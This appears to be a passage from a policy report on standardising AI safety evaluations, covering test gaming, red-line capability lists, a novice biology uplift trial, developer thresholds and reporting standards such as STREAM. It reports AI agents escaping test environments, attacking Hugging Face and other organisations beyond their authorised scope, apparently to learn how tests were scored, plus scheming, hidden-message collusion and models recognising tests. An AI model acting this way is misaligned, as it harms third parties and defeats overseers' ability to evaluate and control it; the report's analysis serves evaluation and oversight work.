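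Nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs, were a bigger problem. The European limit for diesel cars fell by about 85% between 2000 and 2014, but the ICCT estimated that emissions on the road fell by only about 40%. The newest diesel cars emitted roughly seven times the limit on average.

Volkswagen went further and broke the law with software that detected the conditions of an official test, turned the emission controls fully on, and weakened them in normal driving. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, used portable instruments to measure emissions from three diesel cars on American roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. American regulators investigated, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted using the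 software, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

The European Union had already banned such software, but its official test couldn't detect it. In 2017, the EU brought in a longer laboratory cycle and began to require on-road tests for nitrogen oxides and fine particles. The on-road test is also a detailed standard, which specifies the instruments, the mix of town, country and motorway driving, the range of temperatures and the emissions limit. It doesn't fix the car's speed at every second, so a manufacturer can't prepare for one exact trip.

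Diesel cars approved under the new rules have emitted far less nitrogen oxide on the road than earlier ones. The official figure for carbon dioxide, by contrast, still comes from the laboratory. The new test cycle at first narrowed the gap between that figure and emissions on the road, but the ICCT found that in Germany the gap grew again, from about 8% in 2018 to about 14% in 2022.

Regulators improved car testing by writing a better standard, and letting manufacturers test cars however they liked would hardly have worked better. But researchers with their own instruments uncovered the fraud that the official procedure had missed, because they were free to measure something else. An AI standard could include both kinds of testing. It could fix the threat model and the grading while drawing tasks at random from a large private collection, and guarantee independent evaluators the access to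 run their own tests.

AI evaluators have a harder job than the West Virginia researchers who tested Volkswagen's diesel cars on the road. Those researchers could directly measure the pollutants that regulators cared about, and AI evaluators have no equivalent instrument. A model may also learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to do this.

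### When people mistake a pass for safety

Critics of AI standards fear that official tests will give false assurance, as valid certificates did for diesel cars that emitted seven times the permitted amount. Ministers, journalists and customers may conclude that a model is safe because it passed, when the test showed only that it did not display certain capabilities under certain conditions.

Abdu and Jacobs point out that people already read too much into tests that have no official status. The press celebrated GPT-4 for passing the American bar exam, although practising law involves much more than passing it. They think making evaluations more like standards could worsen this problem. But in the long run they want properly made standards to be part of AI governance, with evaluations based on those standards rather than replacing them.

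Paskov and colleagues worry that a standard could draw money and attention away from more promising ways of managing risk. Few people might notice, because it is hard to tell whether a standard is working. If a model passes a test and no disaster follows, the test may have been good or the model may never have been dangerous.

A related fear is that the required minimum becomes the most that anyone does. Suppose two careful companies each spend ten weeks testing a new model, two careless ones each spend two, and a standard then requires five. The careless companies have to test for longer. If the careful ones cut back to five weeks, total testing falls from 24 weeks to 20, but if they stay at ten, it rises to 30. If the careful companies make the most capable models, the standard could reduce testing where it matters most, even if the total rises.

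How companies would respond to an official minimum for testing depends on why they test now. A company that tests to protect its reputation or avoid being sued might cut back once meeting the minimum offers some of that protection, while one worried that its own model is dangerous might not. This is a reason to give companies credit for doing more than the minimum, as Euro NCAP's star ratings do for carmakers.

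A developer's own test can falsely reassure people just as much as a standard test can. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), based partly on interviews with 16 experts, warns that developers may choose their evaluations strategically. It concludes that evaluations alone can't establish that a model is safe, and recommends using them alongside incident reporting and monitoring after release. That advice applies whether or not the tests are standard.

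### Secret and rotating tests

The most obvious defence is to keep the test secret. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that regulators keep the details and data of some evaluations confidential. Secrecy prevents developers from training on the tasks and models from looking up the answers. Chivers reported for the news site Semafor that when Kimi K3 got out of its test environment during a cyber evaluation, the answers were freely available on the internet.

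Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* accepts that audits may need non-public tests, but notes that this makes the methods less transparent to the public and policymakers. Faulty checks like those in SWE-bench Verified can also last longer in a secret test, because fewer people can find them. A company that failed would have good reason to demand to see the tasks, and a regulator that refused would be asking for a lot of trust.

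An institute could reduce this problem by publishing the threat model, the grading rules and a few sample tasks, and letting a second institute inspect the rest. It could release the tasks once it stops using them, so that outsiders could check past decisions.

Secret tests also become less secret with use. Testing a company's model usually means sending the tasks to the company's computers, so the developer may be able to record them. An institute can forbid this in a contract or ask to run the model on its own machines, but it is safest to assume that each use exposes the test a little more. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that a score becomes less informative as a test ages and more people see it, until most of the useful information comes from a few hard items that haven't leaked.

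Evaluators can respond by replacing test items regularly. LiveBench, for example, adds new problems every month from recent competitions and other sources, according to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026). New items seem to help. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a system that generates fresh questions automatically. The researchers asked three leading models to fill in missing parts of test questions that couldn't be inferred from the rest. The models succeeded much less often on the fresh questions than on those from existing benchmarks. The fresh questions covered finance and machine learning. Writing and checking new tasks about biological weapons would take much more expert work.

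Developers can adapt to a type of test even when the questions are new. People type new questions into Chatbot Arena every day, yet Singh and colleagues found that training on data from the site more than doubled a model's success rate on a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits elsewhere. If every hospital task is a capture-the-flag challenge, a developer can train for that format without seeing any of the secret tasks.

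Rotation also makes scores harder to compare over time. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), which bases an economic index partly on benchmark scores, proposes running the old and new tests side by side for 90 days and linking the two series, much as statisticians do when they change the basket of goods in a price index. This keeps the trend continuous, but it also carries forward any error in the old scores, such as a ten-point rise caused by contamination.

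### Unannounced tests and open-ended checks

An evaluator could also test a model without warning. After release, the evaluator can open an ordinary account and use the same model as the public, which makes it harder for the developer to supply a specially prepared version. The evaluator could then check whether the public model matches the one that passed the official test.

Unannounced testing is much harder before release, when the evaluator needs the developer's permission to use the model. An ordinary account also has the usual safeguards, so refusals may hide a dangerous skill. The developer might notice unusual activity, and the model might recognise the test. Unannounced tests are therefore better for checking a developer's claims about its safeguards than for finding the most a model can do. If the institute kept its methods secret to preserve the surprise, outsiders would struggle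 to check its results, and results from different accounts and dates would be hard to compare.

The last option is to require evaluators to go beyond the prescribed test. The institute in the hospital example would run the forty tasks, then spend two weeks looking for dangerous behaviour that the tasks might have missed. It might try different tools, write new tasks for the weakest part of the threat model, or follow up something odd in the records. Developers would then gain much less from training for the known tasks, because a good result on them would no longer end the investigation.

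The open-ended part would differ from one model to the next, so nobody could fairly rank models by its results. An institute might look harder at a company it distrusted, and the company would have no fixed procedure to appeal to. The duty to test further could also become a formality, with an evaluator trying three more prompts and reporting that they found nothing. A regulator could ask for a record of what the evaluator tried and why, but someone with enough expertise would have to read it and be willing to reject a poor effort.

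## Agreeing on which dangerous capabilities to test for

A much narrower standard would specify only the list of redline capabilities and leave the tasks, prompts and tools to each evaluator. Developers would have no single set of tasks to train for, and an institute could replace old tasks without waiting for a committee.

A list of dangers also goes out of date more slowly than a test. Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, addressed capabilities such as helping people make dangerous weapons. That danger is still on all the main lists, although the models have changed many times since.

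Developers and outside experts already agree on much of what belongs on a list of dangerous capabilities to test for. They agree much less on what would show that a model has one of these capabilities, or on what should happen if it does.

### Four meanings of "red line"

People use "red line" for several different things. The table shows four of them for biological weapons.

| Meaning | Example |
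| --- | --- |
| Redline capability | Every evaluator tests whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon |
| Threshold | Stronger safeguards follow if twice as many novices succeed with the model as with internet search |
| Banned use | Nobody may use a model to make a biological weapon |
| Promise to stop | The developer halts development if it can't make such a model safe |

Evaluators can agree to test for a capability before anyone has settled on a threshold. Crossing a threshold may lead only to stronger safeguards, so the model can still go on sale. Inspectors and the police have to enforce bans on particular uses, because no test before release can show how people will use a model afterwards.

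A red line can prohibit something AI systems do or something they are able to do, and the two are easy to mix up. In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines in London at the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and law. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises the ideas that gathered notable support. Several concerned steganography, in which AI systems hide messages to each other inside ordinary-looking text. When discussing loss of control of AI, participants proposed a ban on systems colluding in this way. When discussing cyberattacks, they proposed a ban on deploying any model that has the capability. For critical infrastructure, they proposed prohibiting the capability only in models considered for use there.

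Suppose a model can hide messages but never does so unprompted. It complies with the ban on collusion but not with the ban on deploying models that have this capability. Whether it complies with the infrastructure rule depends on where someone wants to use it. An evaluator told to "test for the red line" wouldn't know whether to ask the model to hide a message or to watch whether it does so unprompted.

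Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished a red line from a threshold. They wrote that self-replication, where a model copies itself to other computers, can be a red line, but that the threshold must come several levels earlier to leave a margin of safety. An evaluator who followed this advice would test for weaker skills than self-replication.

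### What the lists have in common

Most leading developers have published a safety framework, which describes the dangerous capabilities the company will look for and how it will respond. Raman and colleagues compared the frameworks of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and found relative consensus on three dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; and models acting autonomously. Some frameworks also covered persuasion and deception.

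Other lists come from scientists and civil society. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing agreed on five red lines. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025 with support from several Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on limits for AI applications, capabilities and behaviours. The Athens discussion built on that call.

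| Danger | Three company frameworks | Raman and colleagues | Beijing statement | Athens Roundtable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy, including self-improvement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deceiving the people in charge | Some | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mass manipulation | Some | Yes | No | Yes |
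| Sexual abuse images and other illegal content | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Discrimination or other violations of rights | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mass unemployment | No | Yes | No | No |

The lists agree most on dangers that could cause a sudden catastrophe and that evaluators can look for in a model before release. Evaluators can't measure the risk of mass unemployment by testing a model in a laboratory, because it depends on how many employers use AI and how governments respond. Raman and colleagues set their unemployment threshold at systems that can displace many jobs without adequate support for the workers, leaving large groups unable to subsist. That risk may be a good reason for regulation, but it doesn't belong on a list of capabilities to test for.

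The choice of experts affects the list too. In their first draft, from November 2024, Raman and colleagues counted only dangers from malicious use as intolerable. They broadened the list after policy developments and workshops persuaded them that the most likely harms would build up gradually, as people came to rely on AI in important areas of life.

Companies that test for the same dangerous capability can define it differently. In early 2025, according to Raman and colleagues, Anthropic and Google both measured whether a model could help non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but Google's definitions covered only biological attacks. A model that helped someone make nerve gas would therefore have met Anthropic's definition but not Google's. OpenAI used a scale that began with easier access to public information and ended with a model carrying out a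 whole attack without human help.

### Three tests for one capability

Even if everyone accepts the entry "helps a novice make a biological weapon", an evaluator still has to turn it into a test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes three common methods, and each leads to a different test.

An institute that chose a benchmark might write 200 questions about growing viruses and fixing failed experiments, then compare the model's answers with those of virologists. A high score would show that the model can provide information a weapon-maker would need. But a novice might not know what to ask, and might spoil the experiment even with the right answer.

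In expert red teaming, a biologist would work through the whole process with the model and judge whether its advice was correct and would save a beginner time. This tests the order of the steps and how they connect, which separate questions leave out. However, the biologist would recognise a bad answer and ask again, while a novice might follow it and lose a month.

In a human uplift study, novices would attempt a harmless version of the work in a laboratory, half of them using the model. Only this test directly measures how much the model helps them.

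The same model could outscore the experts on the benchmark, impress the biologist and make no visible difference in the trial, so three institutes could comply with the standard and reach three different conclusions. The Forum also distinguishes tests of a model's maximum capability, before the developer adds safeguards, from tests with the safeguards in place. An evaluator could run any of the three tests either way, so one entry on the list has at least six possible tests.

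The comparison group also matters. Raman and colleagues warned against comparing a new model only with models that are already available. Suppose each new model helps novices 20% more than the last, and a regulator steps in only if that increase exceeds 50%. After six releases, novices would get almost three times as much help (1.2⁶ ≈ 2.99) without the regulator ever stepping in. A fixed baseline, such as internet search without AI, would reveal the total increase.

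### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on tasks that together model building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no written procedures, and had to work out which materials to request from an inventory that also contained useless ones.

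The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use it with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' filters for dangerous biology questions switched off. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Five people in the internet-only group succeeded (6.6%), compared with four in the AI group (5.2%).

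The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis planned after the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have made no difference or even made success less likely.

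The conversation records help explain the weak result. The models gave good instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong. The AI group submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but asked for the right materials about as often as the internet group. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

The trial is strong evidence that a benchmark score doesn't measure how much a model helps novices. By mid-2025, leading models outperformed experts on several biology benchmarks, yet hardly any of the novices who used them in the trial finished the work. The trial also makes it unlikely that those models have a very large effect, at least for people like the participants.

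Too few people finished for the trial to show whether the models crossed a threshold such as doubling a novice's chances. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. That is about two and a half times the internet group's rate, so the trial would probably have missed a doubling. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, teams, or models released since the summer of 2025.

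If a standard let evaluators use any method, a developer that wanted a reassuring result could run a small trial and truthfully report no significant difference. A better entry would state who gets the help, what they would otherwise use, and how large an effect the test must be able to detect. For example, it might require evidence that the model doesn't double the success rate of science undergraduates with internet access. Evaluators could still choose their methods, but a trial too small to detect a doubling wouldn't satisfy the standard.

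### How companies decide that a model has crossed a line

OpenAI and Anthropic both define levels of dangerous capability in words. OpenAI calls its highest level Critical. Anthropic labels its two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2. The definitions below come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Level | What the model can do | Who or what it replaces |
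| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal | The human attacker |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe | The training they lack |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Let a well-funded team create and use a new weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 | One of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |

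The levels measure different things. An evaluator can test for Critical by letting the model attack computers by itself. Testing for CB-1 and CB-2 means measuring how much a model adds to what people could do without it. For CB-2, Anthropic uses a fixed baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023, to avoid comparing each model with the previous one.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, and that it was still testing. On 1 September, it decided that Astra had. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI suspected contamination and built a new version from 20 recently published flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In work led by human experts, it also took over a computer through a well-protected browser and gained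 full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

This evidence is impressive, but OpenAI still had to decide whether it met the definition, which requires attacks on "many" critical systems. Another company could read "many" more strictly and wait for more examples. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, even though it meant extra safeguards and a delay.

Two days later, OpenAI released the model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company had strengthened its protections against harmful use. A model rated "Critical" can therefore still be released, but it needs stronger safeguards.

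Anthropic considers it too early to specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed its thresholds. It wants developers to make a strong argument for safety instead, and acknowledges that people may disagree about what counts as strong. It separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't.

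Definitions in words can also change. Version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2026, changed the wording of CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier text focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new one requires a model to stand in for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic called this a clarification. Two weeks later, the company wrote in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2. Someone using the earlier wording might have concluded that the model had crossed it.

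*CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's definitions, says that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had probably crossed CB-1. The laboratory trial used older models, so its results don't contradict this. But its participants closely resembled the people CB-1 describes, so a similar trial with a newer model would be a good check on Anthropic's judgement.

A shared list of capabilities wouldn't remove these differences, but it would at least reveal gaps in what companies cover. For example, Anthropic's policy has four thresholds: CB-1, CB-2, one for misaligned models in important settings, and one for automated research. None is specifically about cyberattacks, the area in which OpenAI declared Astra Critical.

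### Dangers that are not on the list

Critics worry that evaluators will look only for the listed dangers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in areas such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. Their frameworks concentrated on fixed categories such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks.

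OpenAI's first framework shows how a list of dangerous capabilities can become outdated. OpenAI published it in December 2023, when GPT-4 was its latest model. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) pointed out that the company's later models showed signs of scheming, a dangerous capability that the framework did not cover. A model is scheming when it pursues its own goals while hiding them from the people in charge.

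These findings don't prove that lists cause neglect. Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, and a company may search for unknown dangers without having promised to. A company with no list might search even less. But a long list can use up an evaluator's time. If an institute has 12 weeks to test a model and each listed capability takes a week and a half, a list of four leaves six weeks for open-ended work and a list of eight leaves none.

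Several incidents in 2026 exposed another gap. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. METR's investigation found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, the Anadolu Agency reported. In September, according to Reuters, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

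Cyber capability was already on OpenAI's list, and the agents needed it to break in. But a test of whether a model can attack a network doesn't show whether it will do so without being asked. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) treats the Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible Critical level as separate reasons for stronger safeguards.

Evaluators can reach opposite conclusions about which of two models is more worrying, depending on whether they test cyber capability or conduct. After the incident, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and let them find a tempting way to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had placed below Critical, tried this in 56% of tests without the usual safeguards, while Astra, the more capable model, never did.

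UK AISI got a very different result, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In a simulation with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Both results can be correct, because the tests gave the models different opportunities to exceed their scope. OpenAI counted attempts and UK AISI counted completed attacks, so a more skilful model could score higher on UK AISI's test even if it attempted no more attacks. Evaluators could add "staying within its authorised scope" to a list of things to test for, but, as with biological weapons, they would still have to agree on how to test it.

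Requiring evaluators to go beyond the listed tests would answer the critics here too. Raman and colleagues recommend extensive open-ended red teaming to find new risks. They also think evaluators should investigate small improvements in a dangerous skill, even when the skill is still far below any threshold. To keep a long list from using up all the time, a standard could reserve a quarter of the testing period for the open-ended search. In the 12-week example, that would leave nine weeks for listed capabilities, enough for six of them.

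Someone also has to add new dangers to the list. The Future Society considers it impossible to foresee every unacceptable outcome, and suggests using reports of real incidents to decide where to draw new red lines. Within weeks of the Hugging Face incident, for example, the maintainers of a list could have added unauthorised attacks by AI agents. This only works if a danger causes small accidents before it causes a catastrophe, so the open-ended search would still be necessary.

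### Testing for the steps before a redline

Evaluators could test for the simpler skills a model would need before it could do something catastrophic. Pistillo, of Apollo Research, calls these precursory capabilities. He proposed that standards bodies agree on a list of them for each major danger, and that companies use them as "penultimate redlines" in their safety frameworks. A company would promise specific safeguards for each listed skill, and would pause if it found one and couldn't make a solid argument that the model was safe.

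In the hospital attack, the precursors would be the four steps of the threat model, from getting into the network to encrypting the records. If all four are necessary, the model's chance of completing the attack can't be higher than its chance of completing the hardest step. A model that moves between machines in only 10% of attempts will complete the whole attack in at most 10%. Success at each step separately doesn't show that the model can reliably complete the whole attack. If a model has a 50% chance at each step, and the chances are independent, it will complete all four only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴).

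Precursors can give an early warning, and under the right conditions they can show that a model isn't dangerous yet. They are also easier to define than terms such as "meaningfully improved assistance", which OpenAI used in its first framework. Two evaluators are more likely to agree on whether a model gained administrator rights than on whether its assistance was "meaningfully improved".

But a skill that a model needs when it acts alone may be unnecessary when it helps a person. A criminal could buy stolen passwords to get into the hospital's network and use the model only for the later steps, so the model's failure at the first step wouldn't show that it can't help with the attack. Testing for precursors works better for scheming, because no human accomplice supplies what the model lacks. For example, a model can't hide its goals from the people in charge unless it has some idea that they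 are watching.

Pistillo considered the objection that nobody understands AI capabilities well enough to write such a list. Experts might agree too late, or never, on which skills lead to catastrophe, and defining companies' existing thresholds more precisely might be quicker. He replied that experts could start with the skills they agree on, and that companies could settle a first version through the Frontier Model Forum before handing it to a formal body. ISO and IEC have adopted a smaller group's work in this way before, including a test of the energy efficiency of computer servers. But that test measured something that already existed, whereas a list of precursors to a catastrophe that has never happened would rest partly on guesses about how it might unfold.

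## Agreeing on what an evaluation report must contain

The other narrow proposal would standardise only what evaluators must disclose about their tests. Each institute or company would choose its own tasks, harness and budget, then answer the same questions about them in its evaluation report. Readers would know what each evaluator chose, even if they disagreed with it.

A reporting standard should stay useful longer than a fixed test protocol, because most of its questions don't depend on a particular test. When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, any protocol built on that benchmark lost its value, but a rule that evaluators must say who checked the grading would have applied unchanged to the replacement. A reporting standard is also easier to revise, because adding a question doesn't affect old results, whereas making a protocol's tasks harder changes every model's score and may invalidate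 a threshold.

Very detailed forms go out of date, and they don't suit every kind of evaluation. Some require the "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, which is pointless if the developer doesn't let anyone change it. A form written a few years ago might omit the token limit, which can now determine whether a model reaches a threshold. A form designed for benchmarks omits some details that readers need about a trial with human volunteers, such as how many dropped out.

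### What STREAM requires

The first version of STREAM, from August 2025, covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, though McCaslin and colleagues thought it would be fairly easy to extend to areas such as cybersecurity. It has 28 criteria, some of which apply only to certain kinds of test. A report gets half a point for meeting the minimum on a criterion and a full point for a more complete answer. The information has to be in the report itself, so a developer that leaves out the human scores on a public benchmark gets no credit for them, even if the benchmark's creators have published them.

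Three of the authors separately expanded a checklist that a colleague had written for analysing test reports, then merged their drafts. They revised the merged version after 23 outside experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society commented on it. Five people tested a near-final version on two real reports to see whether different readers would give similar scores.

In October 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied version 1 of STREAM, then the latest, to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three authors had also worked on STREAM, but they sent the companies their assessments and considered any objections. The model reports came out before STREAM, so the scores measure how far practice was from the standard but can't show whether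 the standard changed it.

A report must first give the threat model, including who the attacker is, what kind of weapon is involved and which AI capabilities would help. STREAM's sample text describes a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree.

The report must then explain what a score could prove. McCaslin and colleagues invented a multiple-choice test of laboratory problem-solving on which novices score 60%. Because the test is much easier than helping with real laboratory work, a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert-level skill, but a higher score is only weak evidence that it has that skill. To earn the full point, the evaluator must also say whether it chose the 60% threshold before or after seeing the results.

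A sample question and answer are required, but none of the three model reports included one. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons, and Reed and colleagues couldn't tell from the description whether the questions tested simple facts or reasoning and planning. A single example with the pathogen's name removed would do very little to leak the test or help an attacker, which are risks developers may worry about.

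Nine criteria cover how the evaluator built and graded the test. The report has to give the number of questions, the format of the answers and the qualifications of whoever wrote the answer key. If people graded the answers, the report should state how often the graders disagreed. If a language model graded them, the report should name the model and say whether anyone compared its grades with those of experts, since automatic graders sometimes favour models from their own family.

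The evaluator must also disclose any departure from a benchmark's recommended method. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, created the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version, in which a model has to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation, so OpenAI broke no rule. But a reader of the o3 report would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

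For elicitation, a report must at least list the methods used, including the prompts, tools and number of answers the evaluator sampled. To earn the full point, it must also state the token or time limit, explain how the evaluator developed the prompts, and give examples of them if possible. The report must also identify the version of the model and which safeguards were on. Removing safeguards usually makes a dangerous skill easier to see, but on two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests, o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them. None of the three model reports described elicitation in enough detail for Reed and colleagues to give a full point.

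The results must include an average or a best score, whichever suits the test, along with a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs. The best score matters because one dangerous answer may be enough to help an attacker. If the evaluator tried other conditions, such as extra tools, it must publish those results too, which makes it harder to report only the most convenient ones. Of the three companies, only Google gave confidence intervals for its virology results.

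Google's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six tests and showed a modest improvement, but it left out the scores of human experts. When Reed and colleagues added those scores, the model was ahead of the experts on three tests and roughly level on the others, which is much more alarming. They noted that the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model had, which makes the model look better than it is on that test. STREAM requires evaluators to disclose such differences, and to say who the experts were, how long they had and what they could look up. An evaluator without a human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison.

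Finally, the report must connect the evidence to a conclusion about risk. It must state which tests counted most and what results would have led to a different conclusion. None of the three reports specified what results would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, but not how the results would combine into an overall judgement. Under STREAM, the report should also include a forecast of how much the model might improve over the next three to six months, a summary of any serious disagreement among the evaluators, and the time the safety team had to consider the results before release. Developers can easily report that time, though a period as short as two days would look bad.

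Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted, 16 were at least partly met by one or more tests in the three reports, but no single test came close to meeting that many. OpenAI's best-documented test met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, Anthropic's 11 of 23 and Google's 5 of 19. The companies could therefore improve their reports a good deal by copying each other, without disclosing any kind of information that a competitor hadn't already judged safe to publish.

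### Who did the testing, and on what terms

STREAM is mostly about the test itself. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, were more concerned with the circumstances of the testing. They proposed that every report cover six kinds of context:

| Context | What a reader would learn in the hospital example |
| --- | --- |
| The auditors | Whether the testers know anything about hospital networks |
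| Scope | Whether they tested the model alone or the whole product, and what change would make the result obsolete |
| Method | How the forty tasks relate to a real attack |
| Access and resources | Whether they could switch off the safeguards, and how much time and money they had |
| Integrity | Who chose the testers and who paid them |
| Review | Who checked the work, and how to report a mistake |

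Evaluators would also have to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

Staufer and colleagues scored each item in 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale of 0 to 2, where 1 meant minimal information. Scope averaged 1.25 and method 1.15, but access averaged 0.35 and integrity only 0.15. Only seven reports gave any information about access and resources. Only three included any about how the organisation chose or paid people, and it was mostly about the human volunteers in a comparison group, not the evaluators. None of the 20 reports gave a condition under which its results would expire.

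Independent evaluators did little better than developers on these two items. Reports by METR and the British and American institutes never scored above 1 for access, and all scored 0 for integrity. The terms of access can affect the result as much as the choice of tasks. An evaluator given three days with a model that refuses suspicious requests may find nothing, and a reader who doesn't know the evaluator had only three days could find that reassuring. The earlier reports lacked the kind of disclosure METR later made about its agreement with OpenAI over GPT-5.6 Sol, which included OpenAI's right to approve the text.

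The scores are coarse, and 20 reports is a small sample. Staufer and colleagues also looked only at what the reports disclosed, so a low score doesn't mean the testing was bad.

### What a hundred thousand published results leave out

People can read and score 20 reports by hand, but not every result on every leaderboard. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that collects results automatically and shows what is missing from each one. By June 2026, the tool covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and more than 100,000 results.

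The tool first checks for the few settings needed to repeat a test. For a simple benchmark, these are the temperature and the maximum length of the model's answer. For an agent evaluation, they also include the harness and the evaluation's plan and limits. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. None of the agent evaluations had a recorded plan or limits.

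The tool also measures how well each benchmark is documented, using 28 fields such as its purpose, scoring and known weaknesses. The median benchmark had 10.7% of this information. Scores were nearly always reported, but usually without the facts needed to interpret them.

Some of the missing information may exist elsewhere. The tool takes many of its results from leaderboards and shared databases, so it could easily count a setting as missing if the developer published it only in a paper's appendix. The 96.5% is therefore better evidence about what a reader can find in one place than about what developers have disclosed. Most of the results also concern ordinary skills, not dangerous capabilities.

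Missing settings cause the most trouble when two organisations get different scores. Such disagreements were rare in the data only because 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from a single source. In the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, 51.9% of the scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold. The British, American and Singaporean institutes could explain their disagreement over Llama 3.1 by comparing their settings, which an outside reader who has only the two scores cannot do.

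STREAM (McCaslin et al.) treats a report as too thin for independent scrutiny if it falls short on any applicable criterion. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh et al.) takes what it calls a permissive approach. It accepts a partial record, shows readers the gaps and gives no grade, because earlier checklists took a lot of work and few people adopted them. This approach can cover thousands of models, but it puts little pressure on a developer that is happy to leave the gaps. A regulator could reasonably use the permissive approach for ordinary benchmarks and STREAM's stricter standard for the few tests on which a safety decision depends.

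### Rewriting "the model failed all ten tasks"

Suppose a small testing company examines only the last step of the hospital attack, encrypting the records, and reports that "the model failed all ten tasks". That may be true but is nearly useless. A better entry, with invented details, might read as follows.

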